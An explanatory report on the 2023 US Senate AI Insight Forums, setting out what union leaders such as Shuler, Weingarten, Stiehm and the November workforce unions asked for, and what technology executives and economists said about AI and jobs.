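# Union leaders and technology executives at the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums

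## How the two forums worked and what record they left

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the US Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence, called the AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year before the first meeting, companies were rushing to use similar tools, and Congress had passed no general law on AI. Schumer wanted senators to hear from people who built the technology and people who worried about it before they wrote one.

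Two of the nine meetings are the most relevant to work. At the first forum, on 13 September, three union presidents met with Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives. The presidents were Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union of educators, nurses and public employees; and Meredith Stiehm of the western branch of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the film and television writers' union. The workforce forum, the third in the series, brought five other unions together with employers and economists on 1 November.

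Accounts of these meetings usually describe a clash, with unions asking for protection and executives promising new jobs. How well anyone outside the rooms can check that description depends partly on how Schumer set up the meetings.

### Why Schumer wanted more than hearings

A Senate committee normally prepares legislation with hearings. Witnesses read opening statements, and senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each, often on unrelated points. Schumer thought this would not be enough for AI. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, the June 2023 speech that announced the forums, he said that the technology would have changed by the time Congress acted, and that Congress had so little earlier work on AI to build on that even experts were unsure which questions to ask. He proposed to bring developers, executives, scientists, workers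 and skeptics together around one table to argue and try to reach some agreement. According to VentureBeat, he added at an IBM event in July that senators and their staffs would "just listen".

Senate committees remained responsible for writing bills. A week before the first forum, Schumer told the Senate in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum* that the meetings would give committees the knowledge they needed to draft policy. He hosted the forums with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer wanted both parties involved because, he said, nothing would happen if AI became a partisan issue.

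Schumer had expressed a view about jobs before any participant spoke. In his June speech he compared AI with globalization. He said globalization had probably increased wealth, but that tens of millions of jobs were lost and Congress was far too slow to help the people who lost them. His prepared remarks for 13 September, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, placed labor among the "skeptics from outside the industry". The later picture of two camps comes partly from those remarks, although Schumer also spoke of skeptics inside the industry.

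### The first forum

The fullest independent account of the series is *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, by Gabby Miller of the news site Tech Policy Press (Miller, 2023). Miller counted 22 participants and more than 65 senators at the first forum. Around 60 percent of the participants came from prominent technology companies. The rest included the three union presidents, civil rights leaders, the head of the Motion Picture Association and a single academic, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley.

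The hosts planned two three-hour sessions. Seddiq reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that Schumer would moderate the morning, with all 22 participants present, and Rounds the afternoon, when some executives would leave and send in deputies. This explains why the official attendance list for 13 September has 31 names, those of the 22 participants and nine colleagues, including Nick Clegg of Meta and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The four hosts, as the Senate AI Working Group, attached the list to the policy roadmap they published in May 2024. None of the three unions has a second name on it. The list does not separate morning from afternoon, so only the morning can safely count as time when the union presidents faced all the famous executives at once.

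Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI*. The 22 openings would take 66 minutes in total, including nine minutes for the union presidents. Senators other than the four hosts could submit questions only in writing, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*.

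Some of what followed is known from attendees, who told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised AI's dangers to human existence, that Zuckerberg brought up open-source models, which their makers let others use and adapt, and that Bill Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed proposals to make AI developers obtain licenses. Miller lists the impact on the workforce among the topics discussed, but neither account describes an exchange about it between a union president and an executive.

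At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every person in the room raised a hand, as he told reporters in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, gave the same account in Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023).

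The question was so broad, however, that a yes committed nobody to much. Krishna could raise his hand and still reject the licenses that other companies favored. Nobody has reported a second vote on whether regulation should cover layoffs, surveillance at work or an employer's duty to bargain over AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who attended the second forum, told Miller that the vote turned the regulatory question into one of "what" and "how". Any disagreement between unions and executives would be about those two questions, which the show of hands did not address.

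### The workforce forum

The November meeting was smaller and much shorter. Axios (2023) gave its hours as 10:30 to 12:30, and *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) divided it into two one-hour segments. Schumer and Young led the first, on risks to workers, which Schumer listed as job loss, workplace surveillance and "other loss of human power in the workplace". Schumer and Rounds led the second, on opportunities. The copy of the invitation that Axios saw, however, gave the main objective as examining how the federal government could "bolster the domestic AI workforce" and ensure that AI benefits everyone. That objective is at least as much about training people to work with AI as about protecting those whose jobs it might take.

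Five of the 15 participants came from unions:

- Claude Cummings, president of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union in telecommunications, call centers, media and technology
- Austin Keyser of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers
- Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United
- Paul Schwalb of UNITE HERE, which represents hospitality workers
- Rachel Lyons of the United Food and Commercial Workers

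Microsoft, Accenture, Indeed and Mastercard each sent one person. The other participants were three academics and three think tank heads or scholars. Few senators seem to have heard them. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported that the day's forums drew mostly staff because senators had to vote on amendments to a spending package.

The guest list changed before the forum. An advance version named the heads of JPMorgan and Visa, and a FedScoop headline that Miller collected mentioned "big banks". Neither executive was on the list Axios published on 31 October or on the official list, which includes no banks. The closest to a bank was Mastercard, which sent its chief people officer, Michael Fraccaro. Any account that has the head of JPMorgan meeting the unions there is relying on the early list. Axios also expected Ameenah Salaam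 to represent the CWA, but Cummings attended instead.

No one on the September list appears on the November one. Shuler, Weingarten and Stiehm were absent, as were Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and every other executive from the first forum, so the five unions at the November forum spoke to different people. Microsoft was the only company at both meetings. It sent its chief executive in September and Allyson Knox, a director of education policy, in November. The three union presidents do not appear in the Senate AI Working Group's lists for any later forum. Two of September's best-known executives, Schmidt and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, do appear again, but only at the forum on national security on 6 December. The union presidents and the best-known executives therefore met face to face only once in this series, on 13 September.

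### The dispute over closed doors

Schumer invited all 100 senators to the first forum and closed it to the public, Fortune (2023) reported. Senators in both parties objected. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told NBC News that billionaires wanted to lobby Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked". She attended anyway and complained to reporters that senators had to sit and "ask no questions". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would skip what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Both wanted the executives to answer to senators in public. John Thune of South Dakota, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, objected that the format was inefficient when committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills.

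Schumer answered that Congress needed expert help with a highly technical field. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reported that he likened the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that put about $280 billion into areas including semiconductor manufacturing. Rounds told NBC News that closing the doors would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and let senators feel "comfortable" asking about a subject they might not know well.

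Rounds's second reason is hard to reconcile with the first forum, where only the hosts could ask questions in the room. It fits the November forum better, since the Washington Examiner described experts answering attendees' questions, though by then most of the audience was staff. The argument that privacy encouraged candor is stronger. Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they are not held to public talking points, but that there is then "no accountability for what's said". The day after the first forum, Schumer and Rounds said that some later meetings would probably admit the press, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI's wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. In December, Miller still described the series as private.

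Other critics were less concerned that the meeting was closed than with who attended. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, put the combined net worth of those in the room on 13 September at $550 billion, and told Jalonick and O'Brien that she found it hard to imagine such a group representing the broader public. West was not there, and a handful of billionaires presumably account for most of the sum. Despite their difference in wealth, Musk and Shuler each had three minutes to speak. Schumer called the group "balanced and diverse" in a floor speech quoted by Axios (2023). Raji, who took part, thought the organizers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be". Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face and was invited, wrote beforehand that the list might not be the most representative.

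A head count gives firmer ground. Miller found 13 union participants among the 127 people at the first seven forums. The official lists, without September's nine deputies, break down like this:

| Forum | Participants | From unions |
|---|---|---|
| Inaugural, 13 September | 22 | 3 |
| Innovation, 24 October | 21 | 0 |
| Workforce, 1 November | 15 | 5 |
| High-impact uses, 1 November | 16 | 1 |
| Elections, 8 November | 18 | 0 |
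| Privacy and liability, 8 November | 16 | 1 |
| Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 19 | 3 |
| Total | 127 | 13 |

The total is 14 if it includes Amanda Ballantyne, who attended on 24 October for the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute. Either way, unions held about a tenth of the seats. Schumer gave labor a third of the places at the workforce forum, but only 8 of 112, or about 7 percent, at the other forums.

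### What survives of the two meetings

Neither forum has a public transcript. Miller wrote that little is publicly known about the September forum beyond official statements, remarks to the press and leaks from attendees.

The available material consists of prepared remarks, comments made outside the room before or after the meeting, and later recollections. Prepared remarks may differ from what the speaker said in the room. *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts* (Elkind, 2023) is based on such a text. Elkind also reported Altman's prediction of more "great new jobs", which he made to reporters before he went in. Shuler's most widely circulated statement also dates from before the meeting, while the AFT issued Weingarten's afterwards. The recollections include Ryan-Mosely's interview with Raji for *MIT Technology Review* and other attendees' comments on television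 and podcasts. These come closest to the discussion itself, but each is one person's memory of a long day.

The November workforce forum is better documented than the first forum. The Senate AI Working Group's appendix links to written statements by 14 of the workforce forum's 15 participants, and the other, Cummings, emailed a statement to Tech Policy Press. Schumer's office also posted participants' texts from the October meeting in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The appendix links to no statements from the first forum, the only one that brought the union presidents and the famous executives together.

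Written statements are good evidence of what a union or company wanted senators to hear. Participants generally wrote them without knowing what the others would say, so they are poor evidence of a debate. The statements don't show whether an executive answered Shuler, whether anyone conceded a point, or which arguments the senators found persuasive.

Schumer's summaries do not fill the gap. In his closing remarks at the workforce forum (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*), he said that everyone could agree AI posed a "very real and pressing risk" to the workforce. Yet one of the 15, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had told Axios the day before that he would explain why major effects on employment were unlikely. It seems unlikely that Atkinson changed his mind during the two-hour forum, so Schumer probably overstated the agreement.

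## What the union leaders asked for

The three union presidents at the first forum made separate cases. Liz Shuler spoke about how companies develop AI and bring it into workplaces, Randi Weingarten about safety rules, and Meredith Stiehm about the use of writers' work. Stiehm's remarks are the best documented because her union published the full text. Shuler described her own remarks in a speech eleven weeks later.

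### Shuler on involving workers early

Before the forum, Shuler told Seddiq that workers were tired of being "guinea pigs" in a live experiment, but that AI could raise prosperity if workers were central to creating it and to the rules that govern it. In *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery*, written for a Harvard conference on 1 December, Shuler (2023) recalled asking the executives to involve workers during research and development, to use workers' expertise in designing and introducing the technology, and to retrain people whose jobs would change. In return, she said, companies would become more profitable.

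The best part of this argument is that people who do a job know things about it that developers and managers don't, and a company can use that knowledge more cheaply before it finishes a product than after. An executive could accept this without caring much about workers, and could also consult them and then ignore what they said. Shuler said that few companies were listening, and she saw unions as the guarantee that they would.

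Her demand for a share of the gains was vaguer. Two weeks before the forum, Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023) quoted her as wanting AI's benefits and wealth "shared by all of us". She did not say whether that meant higher pay, shorter hours or something else. Consulting workers early would not guarantee them a share, since a company can use their advice to raise profits without raising wages.

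Shuler also relayed the experience of Ed Stackhouse, who had spent ten years as a Google rater, checking the quality of the company's search and AI answers. CWA (2023) reported on 14 September that she had done so at Schumer's forum that week, which was the first. Stackhouse answered reporters' questions beside her afterwards, but his name is not on the attendance list.

In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), Stackhouse said he earned $14.50 an hour, less than the $15 minimum that Google claimed for its extended workforce. Raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. If they were too slow, an automated system could lock their accounts and leave them without paid work for days or weeks. So most raters did what they could in the time, and errors that might mislead users got through. He said Google refused to discuss any of this with the raters.

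This is one side of a labor dispute, but it supports Shuler's point well. Raters could see a fault in the product that users could not, and the company had given them no way to report it. The complaint is also about a bad job that AI had created, so it does not fit easily into a debate about jobs that AI might destroy. Seddiq had listed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among those due to attend, but no public account includes a reply from him.

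Shuler's tone has since hardened. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quoted her in April calling the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". According to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, she described unregulated AI as the biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime" and complained that nobody had the will to pass legislation. She still denied that workers were against technology. By 2026 she was putting more of her effort into pressuring lawmakers, after trying in 2023 to persuade executives that cooperation would be worthwhile.

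### Weingarten on safety rules

In a statement the AFT issued on the day of the first forum, Weingarten argued that regulation would help AI spread. She compared AI with aviation, where she said safety protections had driven the industry's growth. Passengers had to trust airplanes before flying could become common, and parents and teachers may likewise be more willing to accept AI in schools if someone has checked that it is safe. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that rules hold back innovation.

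The comparison is limited because a plane crash is easy to recognize and investigators can usually find its cause, while harm to a child's learning may take years to appear and have many possible causes. Weingarten's other comparison, with social media, fits that kind of harm better. She said the country had failed to act after the damage to children's mental health became clear, and should not repeat that mistake with AI. She did not say what the rules should contain or who should enforce them.

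She wanted AI in classrooms to "supplement, not supplant" educators. She rejected the idea that teachers were Luddites, noting that 71 percent of educators used education technology every day, and said that teachers and other workers should be "coaches in the game". In practice, it may be hard to keep AI that supplements teachers from replacing them. If software marks essays, for example, a school district could use the time saved to give each teacher more pupils.

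Weingarten worried about workers losing jobs or tasks to machines, but she also expected new jobs and career pathways, starting in high school, if the regulation was right. Sam Altman similarly predicted "great new jobs", but without making that prediction conditional on regulation.

### Stiehm on writers' work

Stiehm, who called herself the "lone artist at the table", spoke on day 135 of a national writers' strike. WGA's *IATSE Appreciation, a Power Trip, and Talking AI in DC* (2023) reproduced her remarks. She wanted any AI policy to be based on consent, compensation and protecting human jobs. Companies would have to ask before using artists' words, voices or likenesses, and pay for what they used. She explained job protection less fully, though her union was then demanding that studios not use AI to devalue writers' work or underpay them for it. She accepted that AI had great potential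 to assist artists.

Her most forceful claim was that AI replaces human creativity "with theft". She argued that a person writes from experience, while a language model has none and can only take and imitate the words and style of human authors. A company then sells the result without asking or paying anyone. She called this plagiarism and, in legal terms, intellectual property theft.

The claim combines two acts that US copyright law treats differently. Copying a script to train a model may infringe the owner's rights, and many lawsuits were already testing whether it does. Writing in somebody's style is usually lawful, because copyright protects particular expression, not style. Stiehm acknowledged that the law was unsettled and that she was not a lawyer. Her argument works better as one about fairness: companies were using writers' work, without giving them a say, to build a product that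 could compete with them.

Stiehm was also the most candid of the three about what a union can't do. Hollywood writers had a powerful union, which bargained every three years and had won them payment when studios reused their work. Most artists had nothing like it, so they needed laws. She said that even the WGA could not deal with all its concerns through collective bargaining. One reason, which she did not state, is that the union's contract binds the studios that employ its members but not an AI developer that copies scripts from the internet.

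### What five unions asked for in November

The unions at the workforce forum submitted much more detailed demands. The CWA's written statement was in the name of its secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam. It has the same main points as the CWA's report of what Cummings told senators.

Much of what the unions described was already happening, and it often involved software that managed workers rather than replacing them. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Salaam reported a survey of nearly 3,000 CWA call center members, conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most respondents said that automated feedback on their calls had a negative effect on stress. Some agents told the union that the software's scripts recommended answers that broke company policy, so they risked discipline for following them. However, tools that found product information or helped with training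 had a positive effect on job satisfaction. All the respondents were union members, but the union's decision to report this favorable result suggests that it was not simply trying to condemn AI.

UNITE HERE (2023) asked more than 100 hotel housekeepers to record their assignments from scheduling software. One housekeeper, whose job involves pushing a cart weighing several hundred pounds, had to alternate between two floors four times and switch wings three times to clean 11 rooms. The union blamed both the software's designers and managers' choices about how to configure it. *Statement of Rachel Lyons* (2023) describes a payroll system that the grocery chain Kroger introduced in 2022. Some workers went weeks without a paycheck, and store managers could no longer correct payroll mistakes themselves.

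Salaam asked Congress to prohibit abusive surveillance and to require data minimization, which means collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose. Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, wanted more specific bans to stop employers from monitoring the personal devices of nurses and other workers, tracking workers off duty, selling their data or disciplining them on the basis of AI surveillance.

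The unions also wanted people to be able to overrule software. Salaam proposed that workers and customers have a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human. Castillo wanted nurses to have a legal right to override AI before it affected a patient. UNITE HERE distinguished "algorithmic management", in which a worker must follow the software's instructions, from "algorithmic guidance", in which a housekeeper, for example, can see the reasons for a suggested order of rooms and change it.

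Castillo made the most demanding request of the day, which was to require developers and health care employers to prove a tool safe and effective for the particular patients and staff concerned before using it in care, and to hold both liable if it failed. She invoked the precautionary principle, under which a credible threat of harm justifies protective action before science has fully established the cause. Her best evidence was a system for predicting sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers found that it missed more than 67 percent of cases.

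That example makes a strong case for independent testing before hospitals buy such a system. But Castillo also argued that no AI could be tuned finely enough to predict the right diagnosis or treatment for an individual patient. If she was right, her burden of proof would effectively ban some tools, because they could never meet it. Weingarten's complaint about social media was that nobody acted once the harm was clear. Requiring action only at that point would be a much easier standard for companies to meet.

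The unions were further apart on job losses. Lyons, of the United Food and Commercial Workers, wanted a minimum ratio of staff to self-checkout machines and a ban on stores that refuse cash. She said such stores could eliminate about 2.3 million retail jobs if they spread. She also raised ideas as questions without endorsing them, including a tax on AI that harms jobs, a minimum number of jobs per employer, and continued payroll tax on each job lost to AI.

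Keyser (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum*, was the most optimistic, which isn't surprising because his union's electricians build and maintain data centers. He also expected an "explosion of work" on the power grid. He thought machines might take over routine tasks such as bending conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires, within decades, and he warned that AI could eliminate entire classes of jobs. But he expected new ones too, which the union's apprenticeships could train people for.

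### Law, contracts, consultation and training

UNITE HERE sorted its requests into four groups: collective bargaining, regulation, design that involves workers, and training. The requests of all eight leaders and unions fit these groups if training also includes help for displaced workers.

| Speaker or union | Law | Contract | Early consultation | Training and transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuler, AFL-CIO | Workers help shape the rules | Unions guarantee a voice | Workers join in research and development | Retraining when jobs change |
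| Weingarten, AFT | Safety regulation | – | Teachers act as "coaches" | Career pathways from high school |
| Stiehm, WGA | Consent and payment for artists | Limits on studios' use of AI | – | – |
| Salaam, CWA | Surveillance limits, privacy, human appeal | Duty to bargain over AI | Worker input from the earliest design stage | Support when jobs disappear |
| Castillo, National Nurses United | Proof of safety, right to override | Bargaining over whether to adopt AI | Workers involved at every step of development | – |
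| UNITE HERE | Certification of hiring and firing tools | Easier union organizing | Policies that favor worker-centered design | Money for joint training centers |
| Keyser, electrical workers | Privacy and cybersecurity rules | Stronger bargaining law | – | Apprenticeships and retraining |
| Lyons, food workers | Checkout staffing ratios, fair scheduling | Right to join a union | – | – |

Unions prefer to handle some problems through contracts because workplaces differ. Congress can't sensibly decide the order in which a housekeeper cleans rooms, for example. But UNITE HERE wanted hiring software regulated because its effects reach beyond any one worksite and job applicants don't yet have a contract with the employer.

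Most of the November requests about contracts were for changes to the law. UNITE HERE wanted Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill to make it easier for workers to form unions. Salaam asked that employers have a legal duty to bargain in good faith over the implementation of AI. Castillo also wanted nurses to bargain over whether to adopt it. A union that can bargain only over the effects of a tool may win retraining or severance pay but cannot stop the employer from buying it. Castillo proposed that the federal agency running Medicare and Medicaid make bargaining over AI a condition for health care employers that take part in those programs.

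Early consultation, Shuler's main request, is the hardest of the four to enforce. UNITE HERE pointed out that outside vendors design most hotel software and sell it to hotel companies, so they consider housekeepers' experience only as far as it helps sales. Even a hotel executive who agreed with Shuler might have no say in the design. The union did have one example of working with a developer, a staffing app called Goodwrx. The app uses AI to offer workers extra shifts at union wages, which they are free to refuse.

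The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, reported that union leaders at the November forum stressed negotiated agreements to protect workers, while the senators were more interested in opportunities than in job losses. But Schumer acknowledged the need for a program like trade adjustment assistance, the federal aid for people who lose their jobs to imports. Such a program would resemble the support Salaam wanted for workers whose jobs disappear.

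### How many workers unions can speak for

Shuler and the five November unions all treated unions as the main way to give workers a say over AI. Ben Begleiter, a research director at UNITE HERE, told Miller that union representation was then the best way and "perhaps the only way" to include workers' voices.

Most US workers don't have it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) put membership at 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers in 2025, down from 20.1 percent in 1983. Unions represented 11.2 percent, a figure that includes people who have a union contract but no membership. In the private sector only 5.9 percent were members, and the rate varied widely by type of work:

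| Occupation or industry | Union members, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% |
| Utilities | 17.8% |
| Film and sound recording | 11.0% |
| Telecommunications | 9.6% |
| Retail | 4.0% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% |
| Finance | 0.8% |

Weingarten therefore spoke for one of the most unionized occupations in the country, while almost nobody at either forum spoke for programmers, consultants or bank staff. The figures also leave out the self-employed, including many freelance artists like those Stiehm described, so the share of all working people with a union is probably even lower.

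*Union membership rose in 2025*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, gave a more hopeful account. Unions represented 16.5 million workers, 463,000 more than in 2024 and the most in 16 years. But employment grew too, so the share of workers they represented rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 percent. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics also had no data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so a change that small means little.

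Unions can be effective where they exist even if overall membership is low. UNITE HERE had contracts covering over half its members that required employers to negotiate over new technology, and it had held such negotiations at more than 100 worksites. The unions could also answer that weak labor law keeps membership down, which is why they wanted Congress to change it. Shuler cited 71 percent public support for unions. The gap between that figure and the 10 percent membership rate suggests that some workers would join if it were easier, although people can approve of unions without wanting to join one.

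Union membership alone may not be enough, either. Stackhouse belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, but he said Google refused to meet with it. UNITE HERE said that in several cases it had to strike, or threaten to, to win its technology clauses.

The legal demands, such as limits on surveillance and a right of appeal to a human, would help soonest for the roughly nine in ten employees without union representation. Lyons called unions the most effective solution to AI management, but her statement also described Maria Crawford, who delivered groceries in California for an app that set her pay, timed her work and could discipline her. Lyons said Crawford could not legally join a union to bargain over any of this because the company classed her as an independent contractor.

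## What the executives said about jobs, and what the evidence shows

The idea that technology executives promised the Senate new jobs comes mostly from Sam Altman. As he arrived at the first forum, a reporter asked him about AI putting people out of work. He said technological revolutions always change the labor market but there would be "far more great new jobs than before", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, on way to Senate AI forum*.

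He was less reassuring when a second reporter raised the subject. He said that jobs were at stake "in some sense", but that he was very optimistic. Fox Business printed his next words as "that doesn't mean there will be a great deal of rockiness". But he then said it was important to be up front about that, which only makes sense if he expected a rough transition.

The other famous executives talked about subjects other than jobs. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) named safety and access as the two defining issues and spent much of his time defending open models. He said access to AI would drive opportunity for people and companies, but he did not mention jobs in his prepared remarks. Musk told reporters that AI needed a "referee", as Jalonick and O'Brien reported. He also warned of "civilizational risk" and wanted a federal department for AI, according to Engadget's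 *AI tech leaders make all the right noises at cozy closed-door Senate meeting*. Sundar Pichai of Google wanted government to support both innovation and safeguards.

None of these accounts includes a remark that day about jobs from Musk, Pichai, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia or Bill Gates, though any of them may have discussed the subject in the closed session. The only dispute between an executive and a critic that Engadget reported from the session was between Musk and Deborah Raji, over self-driving cars.

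### What the executives forecast elsewhere

Altman had sounded much bleaker seven weeks earlier. He told *The Atlantic* that many people working on AI pretended it would never replace anyone, and added, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." Patrick Gaspard, who led the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, opened his statement to the workforce forum with that quotation (Gaspard 2023, *Patrick Gaspard's Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*).

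Altman's two remarks can both be true, since many jobs could disappear while even more are created. But he stressed the losses when speaking to a magazine and the gains when speaking outside the Senate. Gaspard suspected that the bleak prediction might be "marketing hype", and a company that sells AI does benefit when people think AI is powerful enough to replace them.

Other executives have made more extreme forecasts. Musk said in 2024 that in a benign scenario "probably none of us will have a job", according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent. Mills Rodrigo reports this warning but omits that it was about entry-level jobs.

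Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'What will our kids do?'* that Altman told investors in March 2026 he could imagine one to five people running a whole company within a few years. Mills Rodrigo wrote that Altman had softened his predictions slightly by May. Musk and Amodei have predicted larger job losses than any of the union leaders did at the two forums, which fits poorly with an account in which unions fear job losses and executives promise jobs.

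### The business case in November

Employers at the workforce forum argued that AI would change most jobs but eliminate few. The best figures came from *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Hyams, 2023), by Chris Hyams, who ran the job site Indeed. Indeed's economists identified 2,600 skills in more than 55 million job listings and rated how well generative AI could perform each one. In nearly 20 percent of jobs, AI was good or excellent at at least four-fifths of the skills. In another 45 percent, it could handle between half and four-fifths of the skills. Law, finance and software were among the most exposed fields, and child care, construction and driving were among the least exposed.

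Hyams concluded that AI would fully replace few jobs. But AI could reduce the number of workers in a job without fully replacing it. If AI can do half the work of a ten-person team, the employer might keep five people to do the rest. Hyams acknowledged this at a conference in May 2025, saying that AI could not perform every skill in any job, but that this "doesn't mean it won't replace workers" (Fortune, 2025).

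Accenture (2023), a consulting company that helps other businesses adopt AI, submitted a similar analysis of customer service. Its researchers divided the work into 13 tasks. People would continue to do four, AI could fully automate four, and AI could help people with the other five. The researchers also identified five new tasks, one more than AI could fully automate, but they didn't count hours, so the total amount of work could still fall. One of the company's examples was software that writes the summary after each call so that the agent can take the next call sooner. Customers would wait less, but unless they made more calls, the call center would need fewer agents.

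Accenture also planned to double its data and AI staff to 80,000 in three years, partly by buying other companies and retraining its own employees. Many of those positions would therefore not be additional jobs. Michael Fraccaro's submission for Mastercard listed new roles in AI governance, strategy and engineering, but not how many people filled them. He also cautioned that AI could worsen inequality. According to the HR Policy Association, the forum asked companies how they could use AI to retrain people whose jobs AI might affect.

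TechNet, a trade group whose members included Accenture, Indeed and Mastercard, used figures from the bank Goldman Sachs to make the employers' case. It wrote on X that AI would complement 63 percent of US jobs and leave 30 percent of the workforce unaffected, Miller reported. Those figures omit the other 7 percent, about 11 million people, whose jobs Goldman's analysts thought AI was likely to take over, according to Matuschak's notes on the bank's 2023 report in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*.

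Even the 7 percent figure depends on a cutoff. According to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, Goldman's analysts counted a job as likely to be replaced if AI could do at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance and complexity. A job would not count if AI could do 40 percent of its tasks, although an employer might well need fewer people to do it.

Gaspard used the same Goldman report as a warning, citing its projection that AI automation could affect 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. "Affect" can mean anything from writing emails faster to being laid off, so his figure overstates the danger about as much as TechNet's omission understates it.

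### Would new work replace the old?

Whether AI raises or cuts employment in an industry depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose a translation company has 100 workers, who each translate 10 documents a day. An AI tool lets each of them translate 12.5. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 20 percent. The number of workers it needs then depends on demand:

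| Growth in demand | Documents a day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 88 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 100 |
| 40% | 1,400 | 112 |

Employment rises only if demand grows by more than the 25 percent gain in productivity. If the company keeps its old price and takes the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more and 20 people lose their jobs.

Two of the think tank scholars at the workforce forum thought those 20 people would find other work. Strain (2023), an economist at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argued that higher productivity raises incomes, and that people spend the extra money on things other workers make. He added that 60 percent of the jobs people held in 2018 did not exist in 1940. Atkinson (2023), in *AI and the Workforce*, called the opposite view the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work.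 He noted that Americans produced about seven times as much per hour as they did in 1900, yet unemployment was no higher.

This history is good evidence that economies create new work in the long run. It is less comforting for people who lose the old work, because the period it covers, 1940 to 2018, is longer than anyone's career. Strain said that middle-wage occupations shrank from roughly a third of employment in 1970 to about a quarter by the mid-2010s, mostly because of computers and robots. He thought most households had moved up as a result, but he did not deny the disruption.

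Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, explained in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023) why the past might be a poor guide. He argued that every new job is a fresh combination of abilities people already have. When machines took over some of those abilities, people moved to jobs that needed the others. If machines acquired all of them, they could do the new jobs too. In the translation example, demand could grow tenfold without the company hiring anyone. Korinek expected some demand for human workers to remain, for instance where customers prefer a human, but doubted it would be enough to maintain wages.

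Korinek set out three scenarios: AI that develops like earlier technologies, AI that matches people at all work within 20 years, and AI that can do all cognitive work within five. He gave each a probability of at least 10 percent, which leaves up to 70 percent unassigned. He did not predict that work would disappear. As insurance in case it did, he proposed a "seed" basic income, a tiny payment to everyone that the government could increase quickly.

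Atkinson thought that kind of AI was a long way off. The day after the forum, in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), he endorsed a roboticist's comparison of such hopes to expecting better car engines to lead to warp drives. His written statement also listed being a consultant among the things AI could not do, but Accenture, which employs many consultants, told the same forum that AI could automate 70 percent of management analysts' working time. The evidence from 1900 or 1940 cannot settle Korinek's question, because no machine then came close to having all human abilities.

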